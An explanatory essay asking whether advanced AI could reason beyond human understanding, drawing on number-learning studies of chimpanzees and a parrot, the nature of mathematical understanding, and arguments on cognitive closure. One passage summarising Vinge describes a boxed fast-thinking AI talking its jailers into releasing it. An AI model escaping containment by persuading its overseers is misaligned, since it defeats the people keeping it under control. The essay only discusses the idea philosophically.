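# Could AI reason in ways humans can never understand? The comparison with chimpanzees and children learning mathematics

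## What the comparison with chimpanzees claims

Chimpanzees are among the closest living relatives of humans, but no chimpanzee has ever learned calculus, the mathematics of rates of change. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the human mind may likewise be unable to grasp certain ideas, and that an advanced AI might use those ideas to reason in ways we could not follow. They usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, rejects the comparison but gives its usual form: AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, and people will understand its actions no better than chimpanzees understand science and politics.

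Mathematics is a good place to test the idea because a result's correctness can be judged separately from whether anyone understands it. It is also where AI has lately advanced fastest. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list the disproof in May 2026 of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős and a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. They also list hundreds of further results in October and a proof in November of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their hardest mental work.

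### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. A chimpanzee cannot grasp calculus, however long anyone teaches it.
2. The cause is the kind of mind a chimpanzee has, so more time or better lessons would not help.
3. Human minds are also one particular kind of mind.
4. So some ideas may lie beyond every human mind, and an AI with a different kind of mind may be able to grasp them.

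Experiments can at least partly test the first premise. Researchers in Japan, for instance, taught numerals to a chimpanzee named Ai. The second premise is an explanation, and the fact that chimpanzees do no calculus is not enough to establish it, because people living 50,000 years ago did none either. Vinding argues that early humans presumably had roughly our potential for mathematics but lacked a culture that could teach it to them. Only sustained teaching would reveal the difference in potential between an early human and a chimpanzee.

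Hardly anyone would dispute the third premise, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because a thing can be of a particular kind without having the relevant limits. A cheap laptop and a supercomputer are built differently, yet with enough time and memory each can run any program the other can. People disagree about whether human minds resemble computers in this respect. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks there are concepts the human mind cannot form, while the physicist David Deutsch thinks people can understand anything that can be understood.

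The conclusion is only that some ideas may be beyond human understanding and that AI may grasp them. The first could be true without the second, because some ideas could be beyond both humans and any machine humans build. The popular version of the comparison replaces "may" with "will". That is a much stronger claim, and it would require evidence about machines, which a comparison with chimpanzees cannot provide.

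### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave an early and influential version of this comparison in a paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and compared the change to the gap between humans and "the lower animals".

Vinge brings up the dog while discussing whether people could keep such a machine locked up. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Given years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely talk them into opening the door. Vinge calls this advantage "weak superhumanity" because it is only a matter of speed. To suggest what "strong superhumanity" would add, Vinge imagines running a dog's mind very fast and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human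 insight?" The expected answer is no. Vinge adds that the result might be different if someone rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, which implies that the obstacle is the wiring.

The two kinds of advantage have different consequences for human understanding. In one hour, a machine that thought exactly as a person does, only a million times faster, would get through a million hours of human thought, or about 114 years without sleep. Nobody could follow all of that reasoning in a lifetime, but a person could have any single thought in it, and the machine could pass on the useful parts. A machine that thinks differently might have thoughts that no person could have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a similar distinction. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, a "speed superintelligence" does what a human does but faster,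 while a "quality superintelligence" can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom also explains quality by comparing humans with other animals.

Vinge's question is a thought experiment that relies on a guess most readers share. It also compares a dog that spends its thousand years without language, books or colleagues with humans who have all three. A human without these might not arrive at calculus either. Vinge himself gives a reason to take such aids seriously. He estimated in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

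Vinding bases the main objection on language. He argues that what separates humans from chimpanzees is having a symbolic language in which to state and improve theories. In his view, a species can gain this ability only once, and later gains refine what it already has. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, whereas humans can think abstractly about many kinds of mind, including minds more capable than their own. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that we can already use physics to learn a good deal about a computer built from an entire solar system, such as how much computing it could do over the life of its star.

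This is evidence against the idea that a future AI would baffle us completely, as human affairs baffle a chimpanzee. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that particular ideas could be beyond us. Knowing how much energy a machine uses, or that it must compete for resources, does not help anyone follow its proof of a theorem. The claim that no second step of the same size is possible also remains a judgement. A chimpanzee could not have described in advance what language would add, and humans might be equally unable to describe what they lack.

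### What it takes to understand a proof

How much the argument proves depends on what it means to grasp an idea. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, and can also discover the proof and others like it. Avigad remarks that it is not uncommon for mathematicians to feel they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it, and quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people also want to know why the steps come in one order and not another. As a working definition, a person understands a result if they can say why it holds, use it on new problems and rebuild its main steps.

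The square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. The usual proof starts by supposing that some fraction a/b, in lowest terms, equals the square root of 2. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. Writing a as 2c gives 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b is even as well. But then a/b was not in lowest terms, which contradicts the starting assumption. A careful reader can confirm every line of this proof and still not know how to adapt it to the square root of 3.

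Counting prime factors shows why the proof works. Every whole number breaks down into primes in exactly one way, and squaring a number doubles the count of each prime. So a² and b² each contain an even number of 2s, while 2b² contains an odd number, which means a² can never equal 2b². A reader who sees this can at once prove that the square root of 3 is irrational by counting 3s. They can also explain why the argument fails for the square root of 4, as it should, because 4 contributes two extra 2s and the count stays even.

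Understanding why a result is true sometimes requires a concept that checking its proof does not. Avigad's example is the old observation that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. For instance, 5 (2² + 1²) times 13 (3² + 2²) is 65 (7² + 4²). School algebra proves this by rearranging (a² + b²)(c² + d²) into (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)², but Avigad thinks that this proof leaves the result mysterious. A better proof uses complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The "norm" of a + bi is a² + b². The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, so multiplying two sums of two squares gives the norm of another complex number, which is again a sum of two squares. A pupil who has never learned about i can check the algebra but will miss this explanation.

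The gap between checking a proof and understanding it can be much wider when a machine writes the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two organisations, including the one behind the proof-checking language Lean, confirmed the Riemann proof a day after its release, while mathematicians were still struggling to follow it.

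### Three meanings of "cannot understand"

The pupil who has never encountered the imaginary number i lacks teaching, which a few lessons would provide. Early humans also lacked teaching, and nobody alive then could have provided it, but if Vinding is right about their potential, an early human child raised today could learn calculus.

With a practical limit, by contrast, a mind could grasp the idea in principle, but not within a lifetime or with the outside aids it has, such as writing, notation, diagrams, computers and other people. Avigad mentions computer searches that have produced proofs terabytes long. A terabyte holds about a trillion characters, and reading that many at 25 characters a second without a break would take more than 1,200 years, even if a student could follow every step. Such a proof may also have no shorter reason behind it, and the result may hold only because a vast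 number of separate cases happen to work out. There would then be no insight for an AI to have that humans lacked.

A kind of mind has a limit in principle if there is an idea it could not grasp with any amount of time, teaching or outside aids. McGinn calls a mind's inability to form the concepts that a theory requires "cognitive closure". The argument's second premise is that chimpanzees have a limit in principle when it comes to calculus, and its conclusion is that humans may have limits of the same sort.

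These are hard to tell apart from the outside because they all look like failure. If one ordinary human comes to understand an idea, the idea was never beyond the human kind of mind. But a pupil who fails might have succeeded with a better teacher, another ten years, or a better notation. Repeated failure under good teaching makes a limit in principle more likely but cannot prove one.

An outside aid helps a person understand a result only if they can then explain why it holds and use it elsewhere. A person does not understand a theorem just by asking an AI whether it is true, just as a chimpanzee does not grasp calculus by pressing a button on a machine that gives the answer to a calculus problem.

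### Whether minds lie on one scale

Many versions of the comparison assume that minds form a line from less to more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, draws such a line in the essay *My Childhood Role Model*. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues a long way to the right. Yudkowsky reasons that Einstein and the village idiot have brains of nearly the same design, while a chimpanzee's design is much further from both. On this picture, an AI far to the right would surpass Einstein by more than Einstein surpasses a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky takes the examples at the far right from science fiction, and concedes that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy.

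Vinding uses chess to question how narrow the range of human ability is. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. A beginner starts at around 300, the highest human rating ever is 2882, and Vinding cites estimates of about 3600 for the best possible player. By that measure, the gap between a beginner and the best human player is more than three times the gap between that player and perfect play. But chess may be a misleading guide, because perfect play sets a limit on chess skill and nobody knows of a similar limit in mathematics.

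Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to ranking intelligence along a single line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so equally reasonable formulas could give the same system very different scores. Humans think of their own intelligence as general partly because they judge it by tasks that suit them. They cannot work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they find abstract logic much harder than language. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and prone to errors that few people would make.

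If they are right, it makes no sense to say that an AI stands as far above humans as humans stand above chimpanzees, or to infer from a brilliant proof that the system behind it outthinks people in general. But it can still make sense to rank minds within a single field. If one mind can prove everything that another can and more, it is ahead in mathematics, however bad it is at other things.

The four steps of the argument don't rely on a scale, only on the claim that different kinds of mind can understand different things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something close to that claim, and they think that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will fail to appreciate what it is doing. But without the scale, there is no guarantee that an AI could understand everything humans can. Each might understand some ideas that the other can't.

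## Chimpanzees and a parrot taught numbers

The argument starts from the premise that a chimpanzee cannot grasp calculus, however long anyone teaches it. No experiment has come near calculus, but since the late 1970s researchers have spent years teaching numerals to a handful of animals. Those lessons are about the closest thing to a test of the premise.

Whole numbers suit the purpose because a learner can use the small ones without understanding how they continue. Someone who understands counting knows that the last word in a count gives the size of the set, and that each word in the list means one more than the word before it. A child who knows this rule, called the counting principle, can work out what "eleven" means from hearing that it comes after "ten". A learner who doesn't know the rule has to memorise each numeral separately, like the names of colours.

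Animals have some sense of quantity before anyone teaches them. *Grey Parrot Number Acquisition* (Pepperberg and Carey, 2012) describes two systems that most species rely on. One estimates amounts roughly and compares them by ratio, so 6 and 9 are as easy to tell apart as 2 and 3. The other tracks individual items exactly, but only up to about four, so neither system can represent exactly seven.

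### Ai and Sheba

Ai, a female chimpanzee, came to Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute in 1977, when she was about a year old. Matsuzawa (2021) writes in *Primate Memory* that the project began as a study of whether apes could learn a language. Ai sat in a booth and pressed keys marked with symbols, with little or no human involvement. She needed 57 daily sessions to learn symbols for her first eight objects, while two other young chimpanzees needed 83 and 104. She started learning numerals at age five.

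Matsuzawa's first report on this work, *Use of numbers by a chimpanzee* (1985), covers the numbers from one to six. Ai could give the number, colour and kind of object for 300 types of display. Shown five red pencils, for instance, she pressed the keys for red, pencil and 5. She could press the keys in any order, but she favoured two orders, both with the number last.

Her teachers then added numerals one at a time, up to 9, and later 0. She needed separate training to put the numerals in order. By the age of about fourteen, Ai could match one to nine dots to the right numeral 89% of the time. She was quick and nearly always right up to four or five dots, then slower and less accurate up to eight. She did better with nine, perhaps because it was the largest number in the test, so she only had to recognise "the most".

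In Ohio, Sarah Boysen taught three young chimpanzees in a more sociable way. *Counting in Chimpanzees* (Boysen, 1993) describes days of chasing, tickling and walks, with lessons of 15 to 20 minutes in between. Sheba was three at the start, and the two males, Darrell and Kermit, were about four. They first learned to put one biscuit in each compartment of a tray. Next they matched one, two or three gumdrops to a card with the same number of markers on it, and Boysen gradually replaced the cards with the numerals 1, 2 and 3. She introduced each new numeral only when a chimpanzee was choosing correctly 90% of the time. Sheba eventually learned the numerals 0 to 8.

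Earlier work had shown that an ape that can pick the right symbol for an object may still be unable to pick the right object for a symbol. Boysen therefore taught Sheba the second skill separately, which took 282 trials for the numerals 1 to 3. The first four number tasks together took two years.

Sheba then found the total of two quantities without having been trained to. Boysen's team split up to four oranges between two of three hiding places in the laboratory. Sheba had to visit the places, come back and choose the numeral for the total, and she could do this from the first trial. When the team hid numerals instead, such as a 3 in one place and a 1 in another, she scored above chance in the first session. Boysen does not know how Sheba did it. Sheba may have kept a running count, or started from the first number and counted on.

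Numerals also helped Sheba with a task she had been failing. She pointed at one of two dishes of sweets, and another chimpanzee got that dish while Sheba got the other. To get more sweets, she had to point at the smaller amount. With real sweets, she kept pointing at the larger amount and was right only 17% of the time. When numerals replaced the sweets, she was right on 67% to 83% of trials in each session. According to Boysen, the sight of food triggered a response Sheba could not suppress, and the symbols let her avoid it. So an outside aid can let a chimpanzee use a rule that it would otherwise fail to follow.

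### Why later numerals should have been easier

If Ai or Sheba had worked out the counting principle, their training records would show when. Once a chimpanzee that knows the meanings of 1 to 4 realises that each numeral stands for one more than the last, it should need very little training on 5, and even less on 6 and 7. Psychologists call this reduction in training "savings".

According to Pepperberg and Carey, the chimpanzees Ai and Sheba learned 5, 6 and 7 no faster than the numerals before them. Scientific American's *Champ Chimp* contrasts Ai with children of about three, who are starting to see that every number has a larger one after it. Ai never seemed to grasp this, and learned only which numeral went with which quantity and how to put the numerals in order.

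One set of Boysen's results does show an ape learning faster as she went on. When Sheba learned to choose the larger of two neighbouring numerals, she needed 111 trials for 1 and 2, 71 for 2 and 3, and 36 for each of the next two pairs. But she already knew what all of these numerals meant, so she did not have to work out the meaning of a new one. She may just have become better at the task. Darrell and Kermit showed no such improvement, and Darrell needed 12 trials for his first pair and 104 for his third.

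Chimpanzees in Kyoto later had a chance to discover a different rule, that two-digit numerals repeat the pattern of the single digits. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) describes more than three years of lessons with three mothers and their young, including Ai and her son Ayumu. Numerals appeared scattered over a touchscreen, and the chimpanzees had to touch them in ascending order. Ayumu succeeded with the full sequence from 1 to 17.

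The errors clustered around 10. The researchers gave the four best chimpanzees runs of four consecutive numerals, where guessing would succeed about 4% of the time. The chimpanzees averaged about 92% correct when the numerals were all below 10 or all above it, but 81% when the run included 10. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa suggest that the animals may have ignored the left-hand digit. That works from 11 to 19, where the right-hand digits rise from 1 to 9, but fails at 10. Humans given mixtures of one-digit and two-digit numerals made some mistakes too, but were right at least 94% of the time. The chimpanzees had learned a long sequence very well, but that is little reason to think they understood how the notation works.

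### Counting or estimating

An ape could match nine dots to the numeral 9 without counting them if it could estimate quantities accurately enough. Ai's response times at first suggested that she was counting, because she took longer with each additional dot from about five to eight, as a person does when counting.

Researchers in Kyoto gave the chimpanzee Ai and four graduate students the same test. Between one and nine dots appeared on a screen. On half of the trials the dots stayed until the participant chose a numeral, and on the other half they vanished after about a tenth of a second. In both conditions, the students took longer with each additional dot beyond four, which suggests that they kept counting the dots in their heads after the screen went blank. Their error rate rose from 2% when the dots stayed to 13% when they vanished.

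Ai's response time, by contrast, levelled off at around 0.9 seconds for larger sets when the dots vanished. If she had been counting, eight dots should have taken her longer than six. When the dots stayed, her time did rise, but a video recording showed that this was because she sometimes turned back to look at the dots again before choosing, and did so more often with larger sets. On trials where she did not look back, she took about 0.6 seconds whether there were five dots or nine. With one look back, she took about 1.3 seconds, again whatever the number. She also looked back more often when she went on to make a mistake, which suggests she was unsure. This fits an animal that makes one quick estimate and sometimes checks it.

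Sheba may have been closer to counting. When Boysen introduced the numeral 4, Sheba began touching, tapping or moving the items before she chose. Over three months of filmed sessions, the number of touches tended to rise with the number of items, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. She did not always touch each item exactly once, as a strict counter would, but young children also touch things to keep track of what they have counted. Sheba could therefore have had part of the counting principle, one touch for each item, without the part that determines what the next numeral means.

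### What Alex worked out

Alex, a Grey parrot, answered questions in spoken English. By age 28, after 27 years of studies, he could say how many items he saw, up to six. He had learned these number words slowly and out of order, starting with three and four, then five and two, and finally six and one. Up to this point, his record looked much like those of the apes.

Pepperberg and Carey wanted to know whether Alex could work out what a numeral meant from its place in the list. They first checked that he did not already have a word for larger sets. He refused to answer on four of six trials with seven, eight or nine items. He also did not take "six" to mean "a lot", since he answered "none" every time they asked "What color six?" about trays that held no set of six.

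They then taught him to say the names of the digits 7 and 8, showing him only the digits and never sets of seven or eight objects. This took more than a year, mostly because parrots find it hard to pronounce new words. His "seven" came out as "sih-none". Next they taught him that 6 is less than 7 and 7 is less than 8 by asking for the colour of the bigger or smaller number. That took a few months, at about one session a week. Without further training, he then compared 7 and 8 with the digits 1 to 5 and was right on 17 of 20 trials.

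At this point Alex knew what the new numerals were called and where they came in the list, but nobody had shown him how many things they stood for. Pepperberg and Carey put seven or eight objects on a tray and asked how many there were. He was right on 22 of 30 first attempts. If he had chosen at random among "six", "seven" and "eight", he would have been right about 10 times. In a second test he saw three sets of different colours and heard a question such as "What color seven?" He was right on all 12 trials. Half of the trays also held a set of nine or ten, and he never chose it, so "seven" and "eight" did not just mean "more than six" to him.

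The researchers tried to rule out simpler explanations. They taught the two words together so that Alex could not attach a single new word to any unfamiliar amount. The objects varied in size and spacing, so he could not go by the area they covered. A second person who could not see the tray confirmed each answer.

Alex could not have deduced these answers, because everything he had learned about the new numerals was consistent with 7 meaning ten things and 8 meaning twenty. To get them right, he had to assume that the pattern continued and each numeral was worth one more than the last, which Ai and Sheba had not done.

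This evidence comes from a single bird with decades of training. Alex's teachers had always introduced his number words in pairs that differed from each other or from a known number by one, which may have steered him towards the right guess. The test also covered only two new numerals, so nobody knows whether he would have gone on to 9 or 20. If he was choosing only between "seven" and "eight", his 11 correct answers out of 16 for sets of seven could plausibly be luck. Pepperberg and Carey also concede that he might have used a very accurate sense of approximate amount, though they think this less likely. In 13 trials they added or removed one or two objects from a set while he watched, and he was usually right about the new total, as if he knew that neighbouring numerals differ by exactly one.

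The result does change how we should read the apes' records, because Ai and Sheba never had the chance to make Alex's inference. They learned the quantity for each numeral before anyone taught them an ordered list, so they never knew a numeral's place in the list without also knowing its quantity. Alex had shown no sign of the rule while learning his first six number words. If the study had ended there, he would have seemed to have the same limit as the apes.

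### Ayumu's memory and what practice did to it

Ai's son Ayumu, born in 2000, became famous for apparently beating humans at a memory task. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. Ayumu then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) note in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* that he was right about 79% of the time and that none of nine humans came close to that accuracy.

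But Ayumu had practised for many sessions before being compared with humans who had not practised. When Silberberg and Kearns gave two people practice, both matched him. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) describes how Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two university students to do better than Ayumu. Matsuzawa still maintains that no human, even with practice, has equalled Ayumu's speed and accuracy on a version with all nine numerals, where players can look for as long as they like before touching the first. He does not say how much practice those people had.

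Other tests of chimpanzees' working memory, the small store that holds and combines items during thought, give mixed results. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviewed the experiments and estimated that chimpanzees can hold between one and three items, similar to a child of four or five and well below the seven or so often quoted for adults. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* gives a higher estimate, from an experiment in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already chosen. The best performers remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

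Matsuzawa theorizes, based on the young chimpanzees' performance, that human ancestors lost this kind of instant memory as they gained language. That performance is the theory's main evidence, and it is much weaker evidence if a few people can learn the same skill by practising. Vinding also repeats the claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, but the case against the comparison with AI doesn't depend on it.

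For a while, then, a difference in the amount of practice looked like a difference between two kinds of mind, and this made humans look limited. The same mistake could make apes look limited when they fail to find a rule that their lessons gave them no chance to find.

### What the gap consists of

The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed one answer in a 2008 paper, *Darwin's Mistake*. They reject Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. They argue that animals can notice relations between things, such as one being larger than another, but only humans can reason systematically about relations between relations. In their view, neither language nor culture alone could explain this difference.

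The counting principle is an example. In the list of numerals, 5 comes right after 4, and a set of five things has one more item than a set of four. To find the principle, a learner has to compare these two relations and see that each step along the list always matches one more item in the set. A mind unable to compare relations in this way could learn any number of separate numerals without ever finding the principle, and the records of Ai and Sheba look like that kind of learning.

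Alex is an obvious problem for this account. Pepperberg and Carey describe the parrot's inference in almost the same terms, as linking "next in the list" to "one more in the set", and conclude that this kind of reasoning is not unique to humans. The last common ancestor of parrots and humans lived about 280 million years ago, so the capacity could be widespread. A defender of Penn and colleagues would have to say that Alex relied on precise estimates, or that one very well-trained bird is not enough to overturn a general pattern. Both replies are defensible, but they leave the theory dependent on explaining away the only study that gave an animal a proper chance.

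Vinding's answer puts more weight on interaction between people, pointing out that a human brain achieves little in isolation. Humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from each other, and cooperate readily within their groups. Over thousands of years, these traits allowed people to build on their ancestors' discoveries and to store knowledge in books and later on hard disks.

Research on people without number words supports this. According to Pepperberg and Carey, there is no evidence that adults in cultures without number words or tallies, or deaf adults who grew up without a language, have exact ideas of quantities above four. These people have fully human brains, but without an invented way of counting they seem to have the same two systems of quantity that animals have.

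But culture cannot be the whole explanation, because Ai and Sheba had ready-made numerals and years of patient lessons and still learned each numeral separately. Chimpanzees also seem to be worse than humans at absorbing culture. Matsuzawa's review *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) lists imitation among the tasks where they do less well. Vinding can accept this, since the ability to learn language is one of the differences the argument starts from. The disagreement with Penn and colleagues is then about how much of the gap lies in the individual mind and how much has built up through culture.

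The source of the human advantage over other animals also affects whether anything could be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees. Vinding thinks nothing could, because building up technology, like gaining language, is a step that can happen only once. Penn and colleagues attribute the human advantage to a mental operation that other animals lack. That makes it easier to imagine a further operation that humans lack, although nobody has said what it would be.

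A mind may be able to learn an idea that it could never have come up with. Pepperberg and Carey suspect that no parrot or other nonhuman animal could have invented a list of numerals, but after people taught Alex part of one, he could apparently work out how it continued. People might likewise be able to understand an AI's discoveries if it taught them, even if they could never have made those discoveries themselves.

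Pepperberg and Carey have suggested an experiment to test whether chimpanzees can do what Alex did. Several of the younger animals in Kyoto had learned the order of the numerals without learning what quantities they stood for. Five of the six chimpanzees still didn't know the quantities when Muramatsu and Matsuzawa began teaching them the sequence up to 19. A teacher could show such a chimpanzee what 1 to 4 mean and then move on to 5. If it can learn as Alex did, it should need far fewer trials for the later numerals than for the first four.

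Success would suggest that the order of Ai's lessons had held her back. It would remove the best evidence so far that chimpanzees cannot grasp the counting principle, though they would still be a very long way from calculus. Repeated failure, with different teachers and methods, would support the view of Penn and colleagues. It would also strengthen Colin McGinn's inference from the limits of animals to limits of our own, which depends on the animals failing because of their minds and not because of how they were taught.

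## The argument that humans have limits because animals do

Most people who think that some ideas are beyond humans don't claim to know which ones. They argue that other animals' minds have limits and that humans are animals too, so human minds probably have limits as well. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn have each defended similar arguments, though Nagel starts from children and Fodor from what any mind must be like.

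### Rats in a prime-number maze

In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, an excerpt from a book of conversations, Chomsky gives the example of a maze that no rat could learn, where the rule is "turn right at every prime number". If the junctions are numbered from 1, the rat has to turn right at 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and so on, and left at the others. Rats can learn complicated mazes, and one might memorise the first twelve turns. But the primes don't follow a repeating pattern, so those turns would not tell it what to do at the thirteenth. For that it would need the concept of a prime number, and Chomsky says there is no way to give a rat that concept. He treats this as obvious and cites no experiment.

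Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, calls the general conclusion a "truism" of biology. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Chomsky expects the same of thought: whatever lets people form some ideas also keeps them from forming others. He therefore separates problems, which human minds could in principle solve, from mysteries, which they could not. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. Ants, for example, navigate by instinct in a way that humans can match only with instruments.

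Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, uses heredity to illustrate the distinction between problems and mysteries. Heredity was an unsolved problem before the discovery of the structure of DNA but never a mystery, although nobody in 1900 could have been sure of that.

### Fodor's bounded minds

Fodor's version of the argument does not rely on animals. In Vlerick's reconstruction, based on a 1983 book, it starts from the premise that a mind must have some built-in structure, because things without any, such as bricks, do not learn or believe anything. Fodor found it hard to see how a mind could have built-in structure without some constraint on the beliefs it can hold. He concluded that human minds are "epistemically bounded", meaning that there are important truths we cannot think.

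Vlerick accepts that minds have a structure that constrains them, but not that constrained minds must miss important truths. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space differently. One uses a pair of coordinates. The other divides space into frames, then divides the frame containing the point into smaller frames, and so on. If the second creature works in quarters, it would locate a point 0.3 across and 0.6 up in a square with sides of length 1 by saying "top left", then "bottom right" within that quarter, and continuing until it was as precise as it liked. It could find any point in the square this way even if it could not understand coordinates at all, so a limit on how a mind can represent things does not necessarily limit which things it can represent.

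This shows that closure does not follow from constraints. However, it is easier for different minds to reach the same fact than the same explanation. The product of two sums of two squares is another such sum, which can be proved with either school algebra or complex numbers, but in Avigad's view only the proof with complex numbers explains why. A mind limited to the algebra would know the fact without the best explanation for it, so two minds could know exactly the same truths while one understood more. Vlerick argues that human biology alone does not prove that humans have limits, though he allows that they may.

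### Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds

Nagel's comparison comes from his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, and Edward (2009) examines it closely in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel was arguing against philosophers who hold that anything that exists must be conceivable to humans. He considers people who have the mental age of a nine-year-old all their lives and so never grasp much that other adults can. He then imagines beings whose minds are as far above his own as his is above theirs. These beings might be able to conceive of things that ordinary adults never could.

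Nine-year-olds can talk, read and ask questions, so this comparison does not depend on the difference that language makes. It is weak support, though, for the claim that humans could never understand an AI's reasoning. A reader of AskPhilosophers (2013), a website where philosophers answer the public's questions, doubted Nagel's similar remark that nine-year-olds cannot understand Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. Nine-year-olds may lack only time and information. Someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain but went on learning for decades might eventually understand the equations.

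Nobody can run that test, because real children grow up, and an adult who gets a nine-year-old's score on an intelligence test does not simply have a healthy child's brain with extra years to use it. The philosopher Stephen Maitzen, who answered the letter, distinguished understanding something completely from understanding it at all. No finite brain could take in every fact about even an ordinary car, including its mass to endlessly many decimal places. That limit is certain, but people understand cars well enough without those facts. Maitzen is inclined to think that there are also things humans cannot understand at all, because a brain has a finite capacity for storage and calculation, but this is still a guess about where that capacity runs out.

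### McGinn's cognitive closure

*Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) states the idea more exactly. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property of the world, or to a theory, if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. This is a limit in principle, because the definition is about what those procedures could ever reach.

McGinn then argues from animals to humans. Minds are products of biology and differ in what they can do, just as bodies do. A monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, and a human may grasp things that a monkey cannot. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons still exist, just as there is light that humans can't see. So things can exist even if a species can't understand them, and McGinn sees no reason to make an exception for humans. He says we could be like five-year-olds trying to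 understand the theory of relativity, but adds that so far this is "just a possibility claim".

McGinn also thinks that a mind can notice a problem it can't solve. The philosopher David Hume thought that every human idea is a copy of something we have perceived. A creature whose mind really worked that way could see iron rust and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of an atom, so it would never find the answer. McGinn believes that humans are in the same position when we ask how the brain produces consciousness. We can observe our experiences by looking inward, but not their connection to the brain. When we study the brain itself, we find objects and processes in space, and nothing in space seems able to explain an experience. He argues that we can't infer the connection either, because explaining physical observations only requires more physical concepts.

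A problem is relatively closed if some kinds of mind could solve it and others could not. Arithmetic, for example, is closed to armadillos but not to humans. A problem is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it, so an AI could solve a problem that humans cannot only if the problem is relatively closed. McGinn leaves open which kind of closure applies to the problem of consciousness. He doubts that even a much more intelligent mind could solve it if that mind still formed its concepts from perception and introspection.

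### Why the monkey isn't baffled

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that McGinn had chosen the wrong comparison. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Dennett (1991) points out that monkeys can't understand the answers to questions about electrons, but they can't understand the questions either. The monkey "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Humans do understand the questions about consciousness that they have failed to answer. Dennett thought that McGinn would need an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely could never understand its answer.

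Dennett accepts that some things might in principle be beyond people forever. He thinks McGinn concluded this about consciousness without looking at the science, and forgot how much people can do with pencil and paper that they can't do in their heads. He also argues against Chomsky and Fodor using their own view that people can parse an endless number of sentences. If people can understand all of those sentences, Dennett asks, why not the ones that best explain free will or consciousness? In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) calls the comparison with other species "a pseudo-biological argument" because it ignores language, which connects human brains and lets each person benefit from the thinking of many others.

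Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, describes the philosopher Uriah Kriegel's attempt to show that the link between questions and answers is a matter of logic. According to Kriegel, trigonometry does not trouble rats because a mind needs some understanding of trigonometry before it can have a trigonometric problem. Understanding a question also requires knowing what would count as an answer. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" may wrongly reply "150 pounds", but will not reply "yes". Kriegel thinks that a question's possible answers determine which question it is. If he is right, nobody can fully understand a question without being able to understand at least one possible solution.

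Mathematics shows how little Kriegel's principle guarantees. Fermat's last theorem is the claim that, among positive whole numbers, no cube is the sum of two cubes, no fourth power is the sum of two fourth powers, and so on for all higher powers. A bright ten-year-old can understand the question of whether this is true, and both possible answers, "yes" and "no". But Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, is more than a hundred pages long and relies on concepts unknown in Fermat's time. Understanding a theorem includes understanding why it is true, which Kriegel's principle doesn't cover.

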